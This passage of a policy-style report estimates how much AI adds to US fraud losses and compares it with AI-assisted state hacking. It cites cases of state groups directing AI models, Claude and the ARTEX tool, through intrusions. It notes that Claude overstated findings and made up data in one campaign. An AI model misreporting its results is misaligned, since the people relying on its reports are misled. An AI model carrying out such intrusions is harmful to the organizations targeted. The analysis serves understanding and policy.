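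AI may add less to losses than any of these comparisons suggest, for two more reasons. First, a gang may use AI to replace workers without taking more money, which raises its profits but not its victims' losses. Second, scammers compete for the same victims. If a gang uses AI to empty a savings account that another gang would have emptied a month later, its takings rise by the full amount but total losses hardly change.

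### Growth in reported losses

Losses recorded by IC3 grew by about 57 percent a year from 2020 to 2022, rising from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion. They then grew by about 27 percent a year, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. The year 2022 is a reasonable dividing line because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. If AI had greatly increased fraud, one might expect losses to have grown faster once criminals could use it.

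Growth in losses reported to the FTC slowed in the same way. Losses rose from roughly $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, about 70 percent a year, and then by about 21 percent a year to $15.9 billion in 2025. These figures are only partly independent confirmation of the slowdown, because the FTC's Sentinel database includes many IC3 complaints.

AI may have increased losses despite the slowdown. The first period included the pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom, and growth might have fallen further without AI. High percentage growth is also easier from a low base. In dollars, losses reported to IC3 rose by about $3 billion a year before 2023 and $3.5 billion a year afterwards. Changes in reporting also affect the totals. The FTC notes that two economists found that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports.

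A moderate effect of AI would not be visible in these totals. If $1 billion of the $20.9 billion lost in 2025 was attributable to AI, losses without it would have grown by 25 percent a year since 2022 instead of 27 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. The totals make very large effects harder to believe. If AI had caused more than half of the losses in 2025, losses from other fraud would have had to shrink since 2022, after more than doubling in the two years before.

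### A worked range

The table multiplies the three factors for the United States under low, middle and high assumptions. The true-loss figures are for 2024 in the low and high columns and for 2025 in the middle column.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fraud losses | $31.3 billion | $68 billion | $195.9 billion |
| Share in which offenders used AI | 4% | 12% | 50% |
| Part of that share that AI added | 10% | 25% | 60% |
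| AI-attributable loss | $0.13 billion | $2.0 billion | $59 billion |
| As a share of all fraud losses | 0.4% | 3% | 30% |

For true losses, the low and high columns use the FTC's two estimates, and the middle column uses Gallup's. For the share involving AI, the low column uses roughly the share of losses in FBI complaints that mention AI. The middle column uses Gallup's figure of 12 percent, which is a share of scams, not of dollars lost. The high column uses the share of spam that the Columbia and Barracuda researchers found to involve AI, on the assumption that AI accounts for the same share of fraud losses.

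The last factor has the weakest basis. The 60 percent in the high column is the result of the romance-baiting experiment, applied to every kind of fraud. The 10 and 25 percent are guesses, equivalent to assuming that AI raises a fraud's takings by a ninth and by a third. The middle column is therefore an illustration and should not be quoted as a best estimate. The high column is right only if three generous assumptions are all true, and one of them, the $195.9 billion, already looks too high. Still, the growth figures do not rule it out. If AI accounted for 30 percent of IC3's losses in 2025, the remainder would have grown by about 12 percent a year since 2022.

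Of the three factors, the part of the loss that AI added is the least known. A survey of people who lost $10,000 or more could considerably narrow the range for true losses, and police who seize a gang's computers can see whether it used AI. But no measurement from real victims separates the effect of AI on losses from that of the gang's size and skill. The evidence is compatible with AI having added anything from none of the loss to more than three-quarters of it, and if it added none, the estimate is zero whatever the other two factors are. Chainalysis may be able to do better, since it can see when a scam first paid an AI vendor. It could compare the change in that scam's takings after that date with the change over the same period at similar scams that had not yet paid one. This would be a much better test than comparing buyers with everyone else.

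## Comparing AI-enabled fraud with AI-assisted state hacking

The range for AI-attributable fraud losses in the United States is very wide, from $0.13 billion to $59 billion a year. Nobody has published a similar dollar range for state hacking, meaning intrusion into computer systems by a government or a group working for one. Ranking the present harms from AI misuse by published figures therefore puts fraud first. That order may be right, but the lack of a dollar range for state hacking is not evidence that it does little harm.

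### Why the two harms have no common measure

A woman who sends her savings to a fake trading site knows roughly how much she has lost. The loss is harder to measure when a government copies the emails of a rival's foreign ministry. The ministry still has its emails, and the damage depends on what the other government does with the contents, perhaps years later. The ministry may never find out. Some state hackers take nothing and instead set up access to a power grid or telephone network so that their government can disrupt it in a future conflict. Until then, the main expense is finding and removing the hackers.

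IC3's ransomware figure shows how much a dollar total can miss even when the offender wants money. The FBI recorded $32 million in losses for 2025, or about $9,000 for each of 3,611 complaints. That total normally omits lost business and repairs. The most common variants mainly hit manufacturers, health care and government facilities, and a hospital or factory that loses its computers for a day is likely to lose far more than $9,000. The total also excludes attacks that victims report directly to an FBI field office, and the bureau calls the loss rate "artificially low". Most ransomware gangs are criminals, not governments, but an organization that a state hacks has the same unrecorded costs and usually receives no ransom demand whose amount could be recorded.

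Dollar totals understate the harm from fraud too. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI referred 38 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud for suicide intervention in 2025.

### State groups that use AI

The first detailed public case dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude models against technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its results.

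Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases. One involves a Russian espionage group that public reporting has linked to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group most often targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and it also stole designs from makers of drone technology.

In the autumn of 2026, attention shifted to ARTEX, free software that directs AI models through the stages of an intrusion. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, says it was meant for authorized testing. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese government, had used ARTEX against government, defense, finance and energy organizations. The group also broke into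 a backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT management company, to reach its customers.

| Group | Organizations targeted | Known results | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful of successful intrusions | None |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | More than 20 | Mail records from at least eight organizations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | None |
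| Storm-0940, 2026 | Hundreds | Most attempts failed, but the group gained lasting access at "many" organizations | None |

Even the number of victims is unclear. Microsoft has said there were "many" but has not given a number. The FBI alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers, but this counts those whose systems the hackers tried to sign in to, not those they are known to have entered.

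The most serious allegations are also the least certain. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to get into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. According to Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the CIA system was unclassified, the full impact is unclear and China denies involvement. The next day the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government and law enforcement since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, does not attribute the campaigns to any country. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

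Some cases that look like state hacking may not be. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organizations and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Two of its members were undergraduates, and Anthropic does not call the group state-sponsored. *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (SC Media, 2026) describes a campaign in which hackers stole employee data from a Thai government system and breached an Afghan one. The "Chinese actors" in the title could be criminals, contractors or officials.

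As with fraud, the question in all of these cases is how much of the harm would have happened without AI. State hackers were already effective before they had it. US agencies believe that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, breached at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, long before ARTEX existed. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group now uses ARTEX, but Microsoft says the software introduces no new attack techniques. It increases the speed and scale of attacks. Estimating the AI-attributable harm from state hacking would require the same three factors as for fraud, and here even the total harm is unknown.

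The evidence is selective as well. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and it chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable rather than typical. Microsoft sells security products and sees mostly its own customers' systems. Nobody can estimate a national total from either company's cases.

### The Bybit theft and North Korean IT workers

Losses from state hacking can be measured in dollars when the state is stealing money. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and within days the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. That theft was about 1.7 times the $893 million in AI-related losses that IC3 recorded for the whole year.

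The Bybit theft almost certainly does not appear in IC3's totals. Among the published crime types, only investment fraud, business email compromise and tech support fraud have losses above $1.5 billion. The five types the FBI groups as cyber threats (data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps) add up to only $518 million for 2025, about a third of what Bybit lost. A comparison based on IC3 data alone would miss the largest known state theft of the year.

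The $1.5 billion Bybit theft cannot count towards AI-assisted harm, because no role for AI in it is publicly known, and the FBI's announcement did not mention any. The hackers compromised the computer of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, then disguised a transfer so that Bybit's staff approved it. The loss equals nearly 13,000 investment frauds of the average size reported to IC3. If AI made possible one more theft of this size every two years, it would add $750 million a year to losses on average, but the increase in the number of thefts would be impossible to detect in a few years of data.

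North Korean IT workers are hard to classify as only fraudsters or only state hackers, because the same person can defraud an employer and hack it on behalf of the state. The North Korean government has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to deceive companies into hiring them for remote jobs, and it uses the revenue to fund its weapons program. The FBI says IC3 identified dozens of victim companies from complaints. Some of the workers also used their access to steal proprietary data and help with other North Korean cybercrime.

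In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude in this scheme to build false identities, pass technical assessments and do the work once hired. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers also use AI to pose as recruiters, among other purposes.

IC3 has no crime type for offences by states. If a company discovers that it has hired a North Korean worker, its complaint might be classified as an employment crime or a data breach. The company might report no loss at all if the worker did the job adequately for the agreed salary, even though the salary helped fund weapons. Some of the harm counts as both fraud and state hacking, because "fraud" describes a method, while "state hacking" describes both a method and an offender.

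### The case for each ranking

The best argument for putting fraud first is that it already hurts people on a very large scale. The Gallup survey suggests that about one American adult in 17 lost money to a scam in 2025. The recorded AI share of fraud losses is small, but total losses are so large that it is still a lot of money. By contrast, most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, and no public account of AI-assisted espionage includes a loss figure. Governments would also spy on each other even if they didn't have AI.

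Consumer protection officials come closest to this view. The FTC told Congress in 2026 that fighting fraud is the core of its consumer protection mission. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026) reports that FTC officials also warned a Senate committee that AI and overseas operations were fueling robocall scams. Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organized crime. But the FTC has no responsibility for espionage, and Europol was comparing fraud with other crimes, so their statements support treating fraud as urgent but not ranking it above state hacking.

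Those who would put state hacking first can point to harms that can't be measured in money, rare but enormous losses like Bybit's, and the rapid spread of the methods. In November 2025, Anthropic described one well-resourced group. A year later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused a single tool, including Chinese and North Korean state groups, and researchers had found more than 1,600 copies of the tool's control panel exposed on the internet. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

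This position has support among security officials, lawmakers and journalists who cover hacking. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described the suspected breaches of US agencies as "a call to action". Sabin (2026) wrote in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* that state-backed hackers were finding new ways to wage war at "remarkable speed and scale". Pavithran reported that President Trump was less alarmed, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us." That is a fair reply to alarm about ordinary espionage, but a much weaker one to concerns about hackers stealing cryptocurrency or planting access in a power grid.

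The rapid spread of AI hacking tools is also relevant to fraud. Financially motivated attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI alert in JC Post. Such data can help fraudsters impersonate a bank convincingly. According to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic's 2026 findings showed that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, better hacking tools will increase fraud as well as espionage.

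The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats AI-generated scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks as harms that are already happening, but it does not rank them either. It notes that systematic data on how common and severe the scams are is limited.

The figures support the narrower claim that far more people are known to have lost money to fraud than to state hacking. Showing that AI-enabled fraud does more harm would require putting a value on stolen secrets and dormant access. If the access that state hackers already have to American infrastructure carries a 1 percent chance each year of an outage costing $200 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, the same as the middle illustration for AI-attributable fraud. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $200 million a year. No public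 evidence favors either probability, and AI would be responsible for only part of the loss.

### Measures that do not depend on AI's share

Governments can act against both harms without settling which is larger or how much AI adds. The FBI reports that in 2025 IC3's recovery team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent payments worth $1.16 billion and, with the banks, froze $679 million of it. This did not require knowing whether the offenders had used AI. Much of the bureau's advice on AI-enabled intrusions, such as connecting fewer systems to the internet, also works against human hackers. AI matters more to its advice on speed, which is that organizations should cut off compromised accounts automatically because people may react too slowly.

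The FTC's Government and Business Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, also applies regardless of the tools used, whether a cloned voice, a forged letter or an actor on the telephone. It bans falsely posing as a government agency, a business or one of their officers, and falsely claiming to be affiliated with or endorsed by one. Such deception was already illegal, but in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds in court. Under the rule, the FTC can sue for refunds and civil penalties.

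The FTC has since brought a dozen cases and obtained over $70 million for consumers. One was against Click Profit, the company that advertised an "AI supercomputer". The agency pursued it under the rule against posing as other businesses, which did not require proof that anyone had used AI.

Still, $70 million is only 2 percent of the $3.5 billion that consumers reported losing to imposter scams in 2025 alone. Many of the offenders are abroad, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the Senate that "they don't bat an eye at the risk of civil enforcement". The rule also does not cover someone who poses only as a lover or a grandchild. According to the FTC, business impersonators took nearly $1 billion of the $3.5 billion and government impersonators about $920 million. The remaining $1.6 billion or so includes romance scams.

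In February 2024 the FTC proposed to close that gap by banning the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether to make suppliers liable if they know, or have reason to know, that their goods or services are being used for illegal impersonation. AI was a large part of its reasoning. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, cited voice cloning, and the FTC's example of a supplier was an AI platform that generates images, video or text. In 2026 the FTC still describes the rule as covering the impersonation of government agencies and businesses, and does not mention the proposed extension, which suggests the FTC has not adopted it.

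AI's share of fraud losses matters much more to the part of that proposal that would make AI companies liable than to the ban on impersonation. A ban on posing as someone's grandson is worth having whether or not the caller clones his voice. Liability would prevent only losses that depend on the companies' products, and only if offenders could not switch to another tool. Its benefit is therefore limited by the losses attributable to AI, which nobody has yet measured.
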